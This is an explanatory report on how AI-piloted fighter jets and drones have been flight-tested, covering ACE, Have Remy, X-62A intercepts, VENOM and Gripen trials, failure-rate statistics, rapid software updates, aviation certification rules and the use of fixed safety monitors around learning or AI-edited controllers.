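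The developers still had to test the agents on the ground before flight. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes software-in-the-loop simulation first, then hardware-in-the-loop tests and computer-generated opponents, then flight. The programme also set what the agents could observe, which commands they could give and how the teams trained them. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, to pass, an agent had to win more than 90% of the matches it started in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. Engineers also checked how smoothly it moved the controls and how it used g.

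Those marks mostly measure fighting skill. Shield AI's safety criteria for stopping a fight included an aircraft descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

The 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that AI agents flew the X-62A 12 times in the first half of December 2022. ACE shared these flights with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme, so ACE's own total may not include all 12. Against simulated opponents, ACE's agents practised close-range dogfights and the laboratory's agents fought from beyond visual range. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, without saying what they were.

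Shield AI says early flights showed that its agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, which made the fights hard to manage. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Shield AI's engineers added this to the training as a constraint, and reinforcement learning then changed the policy. The company reports that precision and safety improved at the next test event.

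ACE flew against a real F-16 in September 2023. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, then let the agent attack, and finally flew the two jets nose to nose. According to the 412th Test Wing, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. A safety pilot could hardly have reacted in time if one jet had turned into the other, so safety on such a pass must depend mostly on the planned flight paths.

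No safety pilot had to switch off the AI during those dogfights. This is a good result, but many retellings overstate it. It applies only to the dogfights, not to all 21 flights that ACE made between December 2022 and September 2023. The published figures also count only shutoffs by pilots, not automatic safety trips. When DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* appeared, the Pentagon had not disclosed whether the agent or the human won.

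According to an ACE programme update quoted by DefenseScoop, the team trained and tested its agents to respect the flight envelope, avoid collisions and follow combat training rules "in advance of formal verification methods". This means nobody had proved that the agents would obey these rules, so the flights relied on tests, the safety trips and the pilot.

The best-known figure from ACE is more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. This is a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behaviour changed. Retraining can alter every weight in a policy without changing any code, and an engineer can reorganise a thousand lines without affecting how the aircraft flies.

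### Have Remy, 2025

Have Remy was a student project at the Air Force Test Pilot School, run with Lockheed Martin. Its main aim was to find out whether skills that AI agents learned in simplified, randomised simulations would carry over to a real jet. The agents had to dodge simulated missiles.

Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents, according to Aerospace America. The best moved up from low-fidelity to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulation. At the highest level, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they would later fly. At least five agents reached the last stage, which consisted of about six flights in the autumn of 2025.

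For each flight, the students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the X-62A. The crew took off manually, picked an agent and a scenario, and pressed a button to hand over control. The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, got hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over and either landed or set up another run. This let the team complete more than 100 test points in a handful of flights.

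Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling back on the stick. On one run, however, the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the stick forward, whereas a pilot would bank left and pull back. Pushing reversed the wings' lift, so the jet still turned left, but the lift pointed partly downward and the turn became a dive. The crew floated up out of their seats under negative g.

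Nothing in the published accounts indicates that this was a software fault. Training in a simulator doesn't favor comfortable turns unless the reward or the limits account for comfort. But people and aircraft both tolerate less negative g than positive g, so engineers would want to know about this behavior before giving the agent more freedom.

It also shows a weakness in relying on a safety pilot. A pilot who sees an unfamiliar manoeuvre has to decide within a second or so whether the agent has failed or found an odd solution. Taking over too readily spoils the test, and waiting too long may lose the aircraft. Numerical limits on g, speed and height make the decision easier because the pilot doesn't have to work out why the agent is flying that way. ACE studied the related problem of pilots' trust in AI, using cockpit sensors in two-seat L-29 trainers to measure pilots' physical responses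 while an AI handled the dogfighting.

Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* adds that the agents pulled just under 6 g, right at the jet's limit, stayed above a minimum speed and needed no pilot intervention. The crew took control back after every run, so "no intervention" presumably means that no pilot had to rescue the aircraft.

The Aviationist could not tell from Lockheed Martin's announcement whether the project had repeatedly gone from flight back to training or had passed through each stage once. Autonomy Global's account suggests it went back repeatedly, with the team reprogramming the software almost overnight after each batch of flights and flying again the next day. Lockheed Martin credits this speed to being able to recreate in simulation what the jet had just done in flight. The students also gave feedback on monitoring software that estimates how closely an agent's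 real flying matches its simulated flying. Such software could partly automate the comparison that the build-up approach depends on, but Lockheed Martin has published no figures for how closely the two matched.

### Intercepts with a live sensor, 2026

In the ACE dogfights, human operators locked onto the target while the agent flew, but in April 2026 the X-62A's agent did both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* quotes the test wing's spokesman on this difference. The jet's infrared sensor pod tracked a crewed T-38 trainer and passed the data to the agent, which steered the jet into position to intercept.

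The new step added sensor error. A simulator gives a target's exact position, but a real sensor can lose a target or report it late. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 successful intercepts over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so people outside the programme can't calculate a success rate.

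A second project, Have Holidays, used the same aircraft in the same month. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that the project put another company's agent on the jet and tested stronger rules to keep an autonomous aircraft inside limits set by its users. Running the projects in parallel saved time, but it meant the team was changing several parts of one aircraft's software in the same period. Engineers then need good records to tell which change caused an unexpected result.

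The X-62A is now getting a new radar. Limited flight tests may follow by the end of 2026, and more demanding ones are due in early 2027.

### VENOM and the Gripen E

The X-62A is a single, specially built aircraft. Two other programmes have moved AI agents onto more ordinary fighters.

VENOM, a joint project of the US Air Force and DARPA, adds an autonomy kit to standard F-16s. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), simulation began in 2024, followed by months of ground tests on the engines, the instruments and the kit. In June 2026, pilots flew the modified jets to check that they still worked properly. An agent first took control in July. Separating the last two steps is good practice, because if the team had first flown the kit and the agent together, either could have caused a strange movement.

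DARPA describes a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control. It plans to test several agents on these jets and then fly them in groups. The announcements do not include the number of AI-controlled flights or who updates the agents.

In Sweden, Saab flew Centaur, an AI agent made by the German company Helsing, on the Gripen E. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) covers the first three flights, between 28 May and 3 June 2025. By the third, Centaur was fighting a crewed Gripen D from beyond visual range, with simulated weapons. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle. In some runs it also cut off data from a command-and-control aircraft to test the agent without it. Taylor (2025), in *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter*, adds that Centaur had learned by playing against itself and that a safety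 pilot was ready to take over.

Going from first take-off to a live opponent in three flights is fast. That pace is easier to justify for long-range combat than for dogfighting, because the aircraft stay many miles apart and a bad decision by the agent is less likely to cause a collision. The distance also limits what engineers can learn from the flights about close manoeuvring.

Saab has since flown its own agents. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026) reports that the agents accumulated millions of hours of simulated flight before controlling a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios. It gives no number for the real flights.

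### Who changed the software between flights

In detailed accounts of these programmes, people decided what to change and approved the new version, although reports often describe an AI that learns from each flight.

| Campaign | Reported flights | Changes between flights |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, 2022–2023 | 21 | Engineers edited software and retrained agents, sometimes from one sortie to the next |
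| Have Remy, 2025 | About 6, with over 100 test points | Lockheed Martin's engineers reprogrammed the software, sometimes overnight |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | First 3 | Saab and Helsing planned further training with the flight data |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | 8, with 27 intercepts | Not stated |
| VENOM, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gripen E with Saab's agents, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

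Aerospace Testing International's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E fighter jet* describes the planned training for Centaur. Even where retraining set the weights, engineers decided when to stop retraining and whether to fly the result.

None of these accounts describes a coding agent that reads the flight data, rewrites the control software and sends it back to the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's and Shield AI's engineers may well use coding assistants, as most software teams now do, but the line counts wouldn't show it. The fighter programmes are evidence that a team can flight-test learned policies safely under close supervision, but they offer little evidence about an agent allowed to rewrite flight code freely.

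### What 21 flights can prove

Suppose a single, unchanged controller had made all 21 ACE flights without a failure. If the flights are independent, the formula used earlier for simulated flights gives the 95% upper bound on $p$, the failure rate per flight:

$$(1-p)^{21} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.13$$

So the record would still be compatible with a controller that fails on about one flight in eight. For other numbers of flights, the same formula gives:

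| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 299 | 1% |

The real record is weaker than this because the software kept changing. If ACE had flown seven versions three times each, the final version would have only three clean flights, and its bound would be 63%. If every flight had used a new version, the bound would be 95%, which is nearly useless.

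That is the strictest way to count. Versions of a program usually share most of their code, and engineers make changes to fix faults, so the later versions are probably better than the earlier ones. An engineer can reasonably carry over some confidence from one version to the next, but how much depends on what the edit could have affected, and engineers can't work that out from the number of flights. Edits also create faults. For instance, a constraint that makes an agent close in more slowly could leave it in a worse position when an opponent turns to attack.

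Counting test points instead of flights makes the numbers look better. A hundred clean test points would give an upper bound of 3% per test point if they were independent and all flown by the same agent. The hundred or so points in Have Remy came from about six flights and at least five agents. Runs on the same flight share the weather, fuel load and sensor calibration, so they aren't independent.

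There is also the question of what counts as a failure. If it means that the agent broke a limit, then a failure rate of 13% would be tolerable in a test programme, because the safety trips and the pilot stand between the agent and a crash. If they failed to save the jet once in every thousand such events, the risk of a crash would be

$$0.13 \times 0.001 = 0.00013$$

or about one in 7,700 flights. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented for the example. The calculation shows why test teams can fly a controller whose reliability they don't yet know, and why a safe test series says more about the protection around the controller than about the controller. It also requires the protection to work in the very situations that the agent creates. A policy that tends to fail in steep dives close to the ground would be likely to produce failures just where recovery is hardest.

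Besides showing whether the controller fails, each flight records thousands of measurements that engineers can compare with the simulation. In the height example, a single climb at 4 radians a second exposed the missing delay. Twenty-one well-chosen flights can therefore improve a simulator a great deal, even though they provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

### Changing the software within hours

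The people who run these programmes want to update software faster. An official quoted by the 412th Test Wing said that the team could fly the agents, update them and fly them again within hours, without raising airworthiness or safety problems. Saab wants to update software in days and weeks instead of months and years, according to Jennings in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects its agents could enter operational testing or use within months.

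Teams have good reasons to hurry. Engineers fix a fault more easily while the flight is fresh in their minds, and they can fly the new version in the same weather on the same aircraft. Test jets are also scarce. A team that had to wait months after every edit would make fewer edits and might leave known faults in place.

But an edit made in hours leaves only hours for testing it. At two flights a day, which the X-62A team has managed, 299 flights would take about five months, and no team will do that for every version. Teams therefore have to rely mainly on tests that a computer can repeat overnight and on protection that the edit didn't change. The official quoted by the 412th Test Wing said the design of the safety trips was the key to the fast pace. That argument is sound for the risk of losing the aircraft during the test, but the new agent may still be worse than the old one, and the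 difference may appear only in conditions that the next flight doesn't cover.

How much to repeat should depend on what changed. If an engineer edits one branch of a readable program, a reviewer can often work out which flights would have run that branch and repeat only those. This doesn't work for retraining, because each weight affects the policy's response in many states. After retraining, engineers should rerun every automated test, repeat the bench test on the flight computer, and fly a few of the benign points again before returning to the point where the old version failed. The same rule should apply to a coding agent that may edit any file, unless the engineers can show that its changes were confined to one part of the code.

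With a tablet like Have Remy's, which held several agents, a crew could carry the old version alongside the new one and fly both through the same test point within minutes. This would show directly whether the update had helped, and the crew could go back to the old version if it hadn't. But the crew could also select the wrong file, so the aircraft should check each version's digital fingerprint before handing over control.

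### Bolder testing with small drones

It is reasonable to fly a coding agent's edits on a small drone much earlier than on anything larger, because a crash does far less damage. A 1 kg drone at 10 metres a second has 50 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 250 million joules for a 12-tonne fighter at 400 knots. The drone's propellers can still injure someone, but with people kept out of the test area, a crash only breaks a few parts, which take an afternoon to replace.

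A net around the flight area stops a runaway drone and removes most of the danger to people outside. Where there is no room for a net, a tether can limit how far and how high the drone flies. But the tether adds weight and pulls on the drone, so the controller behaves differently than in free flight, and a slack tether can catch in the propellers. Engineers should use tethered flights to check for gross faults, and should measure performance without the tether.

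Radio override lets a person on the ground take control, but the pilot may still depend on code the agent has edited. On most multicopters, the pilot's sticks set targets for the same attitude and rate loops that keep the drone level, rather than driving the motors directly. If the agent's edit broke those loops, switching to manual control leaves the pilot flying with the broken code. The override should therefore switch to an untouched copy of the original loops or cut the motors, and the code that does this must be outside the editable region.

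Even a good override may come too late, because a drone with an unstable attitude loop can flip in a fraction of a second, faster than most people can find the switch. A late override doesn't matter much if the drone is inside a net and low over a soft floor. With its motors off, a drone falls from two metres in about 0.6 seconds and lands at just over 6 metres a second.

Cheap flights also make it practical to test one version many times. A test team could fly a frozen version 299 times, for a minute each, in about five hours, plus the time for charging batteries. If none of the flights failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1% at 95% confidence, which no fighter programme has come close to showing for one version of an agent. The result would apply only to that drone, in still air, inside that net. Outdoors there is wind, no net, and no pilot on board to take over, so the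 build-up has to start again with gentle flights over empty ground.

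## Approval rules and changes after approval

A laboratory that flies an agent's controller inside a net in its own building can usually approve the flight itself. Outdoors, the decision also involves other people, because the aircraft could fall on them or hit another aircraft. How much evidence they want depends on the purpose of the flight. Permission to test an aircraft is much easier to get than approval to sell it or carry passengers in it, so a controller that has flown may still be years away from approval for routine use.

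### Permission to test and approval for routine use

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an experimental certificate for research flights, with limits such as keeping away from densely populated areas and carrying no paying passengers. These limits protect the public, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the controller is correct. A drone under 55 pounds doesn't need an airworthiness certificate, but its pilot must check that it is safe to fly and normally must keep it in sight. Someone could therefore fly a small drone over an empty field using an agent's control code that no official has read.

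To get an aircraft certified for routine use, the company that designs it has to show the regulator that every system does its job and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, states that an aircraft with a standard certificate must be certified again before it can carry AI. Companies also remain responsible for their products and evidence, however they produced them. An engineer who signs for a coding agent's work is responsible for it, just as they would be for a colleague's work, but the agent can't share that responsibility. The roadmap tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, because calling it a copilot makes it unclear who is responsible.

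The US armed services approve their own aircraft. Air Force airworthiness officials can certify a design for service or release an aircraft for a limited purpose, such as a series of tests. Their main reference is MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook of criteria that covers flight control and software. A test also needs approval from the safety review described in the previous section, which assesses whether that particular flight is acceptable. The AI fighters therefore had official permission to fly, but only in supervised tests. This does not show that anyone would accept the same agents without a safety pilot.

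### What DO-178C requires

Most software on certified airliners follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard that regulators in the United States and Europe accept. The standard isn't a law, so a company may propose another method. Its requirements depend on how much harm a failure could do. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as the control loops of an airliner with electronic flight controls, while level E covers software with no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

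Engineers break the written requirements for the aircraft down into requirements for each system and then for the software. Every piece of code has to trace back to a requirement, and engineers write the tests from the requirements rather than from the code. They keep each version, with its documents and test results, under configuration control so they can identify exactly which software is on an aircraft and explain why it differs from the previous version.

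They also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. Take one line from a monitor that protects an altitude floor:

```
if height < 12 and descent_rate > 5: brake()
```

A single test in which both the height and speed conditions are true runs the whole line, which is enough at level C. Level B also needs a test in which the drone does not brake. Level A needs three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the height condition true and one with only the speed condition true, because the tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unneeded.

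A program written by an automated search can pass these tests and still fit DO-178C badly. Guo and colleagues' lander fires its main engine when it falls faster than 1.0 in the top band of height. The search kept that number because the score went up, and no requirement led to it. An engineer could later write a requirement that the craft shall brake above 1.0, but a test based on it would only confirm what the code already does. The standard allows requirements that don't come from a higher level if engineers justify them and examine their effect on safety. They would have to justify each threshold, for example by explaining why this one is 1.0 rather than 0.8 or 1.5. The audit Jain and Linares used, undoing the agent's edits one at a time, could provide part of the explanation because it shows which edits mattered.

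Programs found by automated search tend to contain leftover code, which engineers have to remove or justify. At the higher assurance levels, somebody other than the author has to do much of the checking, so an agent that writes both the program and its tests doesn't provide the independence the standard requires. Configuration control is the easiest requirement to meet, because a well-built search loop already logs every version.

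Neural networks fit the approval rules less well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace a requirement to an individual weight. Test coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises every part of the network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and show almost nothing.

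The rules therefore depend on what the AI system changed:

| What the AI system produced | Likely treatment in certification |
|---|---|
| New gains | Data in ordinary software, under DO-178C |
| A new program | Ordinary software, under DO-178C, whoever wrote it |
| A network trained on labelled examples | Machine learning, which needs extra evidence |
| A policy from reinforcement learning | Machine learning, with less settled guidance |
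| A controller that keeps learning in flight | Still a research topic |

The coding agent stays on the ground, so regulators would treat it as a tool. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes that a tool may not need its own approval if people or other software fully and independently check its output. Jain and colleagues used the same reasoning to accept spacecraft controllers from a language model without trusting the model. Without such checks, EASA wants the tool approved to a standard that matches the risk.

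### American and European plans for machine learning

Existing regulations require an aircraft's systems to work as intended and fail safely. The FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for AI that has finished learning, but the methods for showing compliance are incomplete.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI is fixed before it flies. Engineers may collect data in service and train a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often they can update it. Learning AI keeps changing during operation, so nobody can approve each version in advance, and engineers would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. It gave learning AI a lower priority and expected it to remain at the discovery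 stage for more than three years.

The roadmap is a nonbinding plan. For now, companies agree with the FAA on the evidence needed for each project and record it in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins had to document the network's operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA approved the method at level D, and the network had to meet the full requirements even though it was a small part of a larger system. This is a useful precedent for assessing a learned function, but a pilot can ignore a bad altitude recommendation, whereas a faulty attitude-control loop acts within milliseconds.

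The EU's AI Act is already law, and EASA is fitting the Act's requirements into aviation regulation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposed general standards for AI systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, but by September EASA had not published its responses or its planned second proposal, which would apply the standards to particular parts of aviation.

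EASA released a separate draft, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent. These additions bring it much closer to covering an autonomous drone with a learned policy, but the paper is only guidance. EASA can still approve individual projects by attaching special conditions. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* justifies one such condition by stating that existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

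### Standards and military policy

Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. Its first issue excludes most of the controllers in this field. The draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. It requires all training to take place before deployment and allows software no more critical than level C.

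An airliner's control loops are level A, so the draft does not cover them, however engineers trained them. For a small drone, the FAA suggests that level D may be enough even for a system that could cause loss of control. A drone's controller could therefore meet the draft's criticality limit, but the draft would still exclude a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from one ballot. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what would have to change for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

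Publication may not settle the matter. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how engineers develop a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. The agency wants evidence about the finished model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how well the data cover its operating conditions. That approach may suit automated search better, because engineers can measure the controller an agent produced even if the agent's route to it, with hundreds of discarded attempts, can be hard to justify.

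ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance, the independent on-board monitoring described earlier. Unlike the machine-learning standard, it is already published (2017, revised 2021). It describes how to bound a complex function with monitors and backups, but following it doesn't by itself give permission to fly. A regulator still has to accept it for the project.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, is binding policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and some autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before fielding. Any change made after a weapon's operational testing must undergo further testing, starting with regression tests, to show that critical safety features still work. The directive does not replace airworthiness approval.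 A reconnaissance drone with an AI-written attitude loop could fall outside it and still be dangerous to fly.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Main gap for AI-modified controllers |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Accepted method, not a law | Doesn't fit learned networks |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, not binding | No detailed method of approval |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Advanced automation |
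| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Creates no binding rules |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft standard | Reinforcement learning, learning in flight, levels A and B |
| ASTM F3269 | Published, voluntary | Bounds a controller without showing that it performs well |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US Department of Defense | Covers weapons, not airworthiness in general |

### The case for freezing an approved controller

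Every proof and test in the earlier sections applies to one version of the code. If the controller changes in flight, it is no longer the one that engineers tested. The FAA warns that a learning system can adapt in ways that degrade its performance, or learn something inaccurate. If a hundred aircraft in a fleet each learn from their own flights, they soon carry a hundred different controllers, and a safe year on one is weaker evidence that the others are safe. After an accident, investigators would also need to recover the exact weights the controller had at that moment.

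The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, showed that adaptive control could be dangerous long before anyone used neural networks for it. The third X-15 had an adaptive system, the MH-96, which raised its own gains until it detected the start of a small oscillation, then held them near that point. This let the aircraft respond similarly across most of its range, from thick air to the edge of space, even though its control surfaces had very different effects in those conditions.

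On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance during a climb degraded the controls and added to the workload of the pilot, Michael Adams. The aircraft drifted off heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin into an upside-down dive, but the control system then began to oscillate. The thickening air made the control surfaces more effective, so the gains needed to come down, but the oscillation kept the system from reducing the pitch gain. The oscillation grew until the aircraft broke up at more than 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

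The adaptive system was only part of the cause. The accident board concluded that Adams lost control because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, but the system then prevented what might have been a recovery. That aircraft had made 64 earlier flights with the system, and none had tested how it would behave after a spin at that speed. A controller that changes itself needs tests in the conditions where its method of adapting might fail, and those conditions can be hard to identify in advance.

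### The case for letting it adapt

An aircraft keeps changing after its code is frozen. Batteries age, propellers wear and a damaged control surface may stop moving. A fixed controller needs wide margins to handle these changes, and those margins reduce performance on an undamaged aircraft. Ferede and colleagues, for example, found that wider randomisation made their racing drones slower.

In the 2000s, NASA tested a modified F-15 with a neural network that adapted in flight, adding corrections to a conventional control law. In one series of tests, engineers simulated one of the horizontal tail surfaces freezing in place. On a fighter, these surfaces control both pitch and roll, so a frozen one makes the aircraft roll when the pilot wants it only to pitch. Pilots flew in formation with the adaptation on and off. With it on, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards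 pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and make the swings worse. A test of pitch alone would have missed this problem.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, went much further by retraining the control policy of a 192-gram quadrotor at the University of Zurich while it flew. The drone started with a cautious policy trained in simulation on a simple model. A workstation on the ground compared the drone's motion with the model's predictions and trained a second network to estimate the difference. The workstation then retrained the policy in the corrected simulator, starting each short simulated flight from a recent state of the real drone. One round took about nine seconds. The drone could keep flying during retraining because running the policy takes only about a tenth of a millisecond.

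The system also chose how fast to fly. It kept the path fixed and changed a time scale $\alpha$, so that halving $\alpha$ meant flying the same path in half the time. It looked for the value that minimised

$$J(\alpha) = \lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha + \lambda_{\text{safe}}\sum_k \Psi\big(E_k(\alpha) - E_{\text{th}}\big)$$

where $E_k$ is the predicted deviation from the planned path at step $k$ and $E_{\text{th}}$ is the deviation the researchers were willing to allow. The function $\Psi$ is close to zero well below that threshold and rises steadily above it. When the drone followed its path closely, the first term pushed it to fly faster. When it strayed too far, the second term slowed it down.

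The drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second after about 100 seconds of flight on a straight course flown back and forth, and from 2.2 to 7.2 on a figure-eight. The researchers also added a 60-gram weight, clipped the propellers, and did both together. Each change caused large errors at first, but one update removed most of them, and the drone then sped up to a lower top speed that suited its condition. The system also cut the flight time on an inspection route from 12 seconds to 7 with a fan blowing across it.

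The increase in speed is weaker evidence for adaptation than the recovery from damage. The drone began with a deliberately cautious policy, so much of the gain came from removing that caution. Geles and colleagues' racing drones reached 22 metres a second with policies that stayed fixed in flight, although they were different drones on a different course. A drone with a fixed policy can fly very fast when engineers know the aircraft well, but the policy can't adapt to newly clipped propellers.

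The safety constraint in Zurich was also a penalty rather than a hard limit, so the system may accept some extra deviation if the gain in speed outweighs it, though in simulated comparisons the tracking error stayed below the 35-centimetre threshold. The prediction of $E_k$ depends partly on the learned model, and if that model is wrong, the penalty may be wrong too. Motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's position, which removed another source of error. The policy was updated 12 times in about 100 seconds, so each version flew for only eight or nine seconds and nobody could approve them one at a time.

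### Approving a range of changes

Regulators could approve a range of controllers in advance and let the software choose within it. Engineers already do a simple version of this when they let gains vary with airspeed according to a fixed rule. The researchers behind the Zurich system set similar ranges around its learning. They fixed the highest and lowest values of $\alpha$, limited the thrust command, capped the commanded rotation at 6 radians a second, and left the innermost rate loop unchanged. Late in the flights, the policy often commanded rotation at the cap. Whoever approves a range should therefore assume that an optimiser will settle at its edge.

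An approved range of gains has to be safe for every combination of gains within it. Suppose the height controller has a real delay of 100 milliseconds, and engineers want a phase margin (the extra lag it can tolerate before it oscillates) of at least 30 degrees. They test $k_p = 4$ with $k_d = 2.8$, then $k_p = 15$ with $k_d = 5.4$, and both pass. Those two tests don't show that every $k_p$ from 4 to 15 would pass with every $k_d$ from 2.8 to 5.4.

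| $k_p$ | $k_d$ | Phase margin with a 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 47° |
| 4 | 5.4 | 51° |
| 15 | 5.4 | 31° |
| 15 | 2.8 | 14° |

The last combination is inside both ranges but has less than half the required margin. If an agent raised $k_p$ before $k_d$, the aircraft would fly with that combination until the agent raised $k_d$. The engineers could instead approve a rule that ties $k_d$ to $k_p$, or check the whole region. They also need to limit how quickly the gains may change, because switching between two stable controllers can itself make an aircraft unstable.

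Setting a range for each parameter works well for a few gains. It is much harder for a network with thousands of weights, because a range for each weight is little help in predicting how the aircraft will fly. For a network, it makes more sense to limit its commands and the states the aircraft may enter.

### Re-testing in proportion to the edit

Changes outside an approved range need a new decision, but not always a complete new approval. US civil rules call a design change minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or operation, and major otherwise. The FAA also wants methods for AI updates to be proportional to the change. For example, a corrected label on a maintenance screen should take less work to approve than a new control law.

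The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect, as the one-digit change to the height controller's gain showed, so engineers repeat the tests for every function the edit could affect. After retraining, they repeat all of the automated tests. They also have to account for changes to the system around the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA guidance that requires a new analysis when a trained model is moved to different hardware, even if every weight stays the same.

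An aircraft could still benefit from its own experience under this system. It could record data in service, engineers could use the data to train a new version on the ground, and the fleet could receive that version after testing. The Zurich drone could learn in a netted laboratory for two minutes and stop, and its final policy could then go through the ordinary tests for a frozen controller. Both would be learned AI rather than learning AI, which makes approval much easier. But an aircraft that loses part of its tail in flight would need to adapt before engineers could train and test a new version.

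### Keeping the monitor fixed

A fixed monitor could allow faster changes to the controller, because approval would depend mainly on the monitor and backup. The X-62A is the best working example, since its safety trips stayed the same while the AI agents changed. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" in an interview with The Air Current, and said they were allowed to fly the aircraft because the trips had not changed.

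Civil approval would need more than this precedent, since every X-62A flight also had a safety pilot. The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research topic and asks why, if a backup can guarantee safety, it isn't the main controller. On many aircraft, the backup can't be the main controller because it can only level the wings, climb or stop, which is safe but doesn't complete a flight. The FAA also asks how confident anyone can be in that guarantee. Engineers would have to show that the monitor detects every kind of dangerous failure the changing controller could cause, early enough for the backup to work.

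Protecting the aircraft with a fixed monitor and backup is harder when the agent can change the inner loops. A monitor that checked only height and position would have detected the X-15's oscillation too late, because the damage came from rapid changes in load. It would have needed to track the pitching motion and the control surfaces, and to switch to a backup with lower gains. The fixed part has to cover more of these failures when the agent may change more of the controller.
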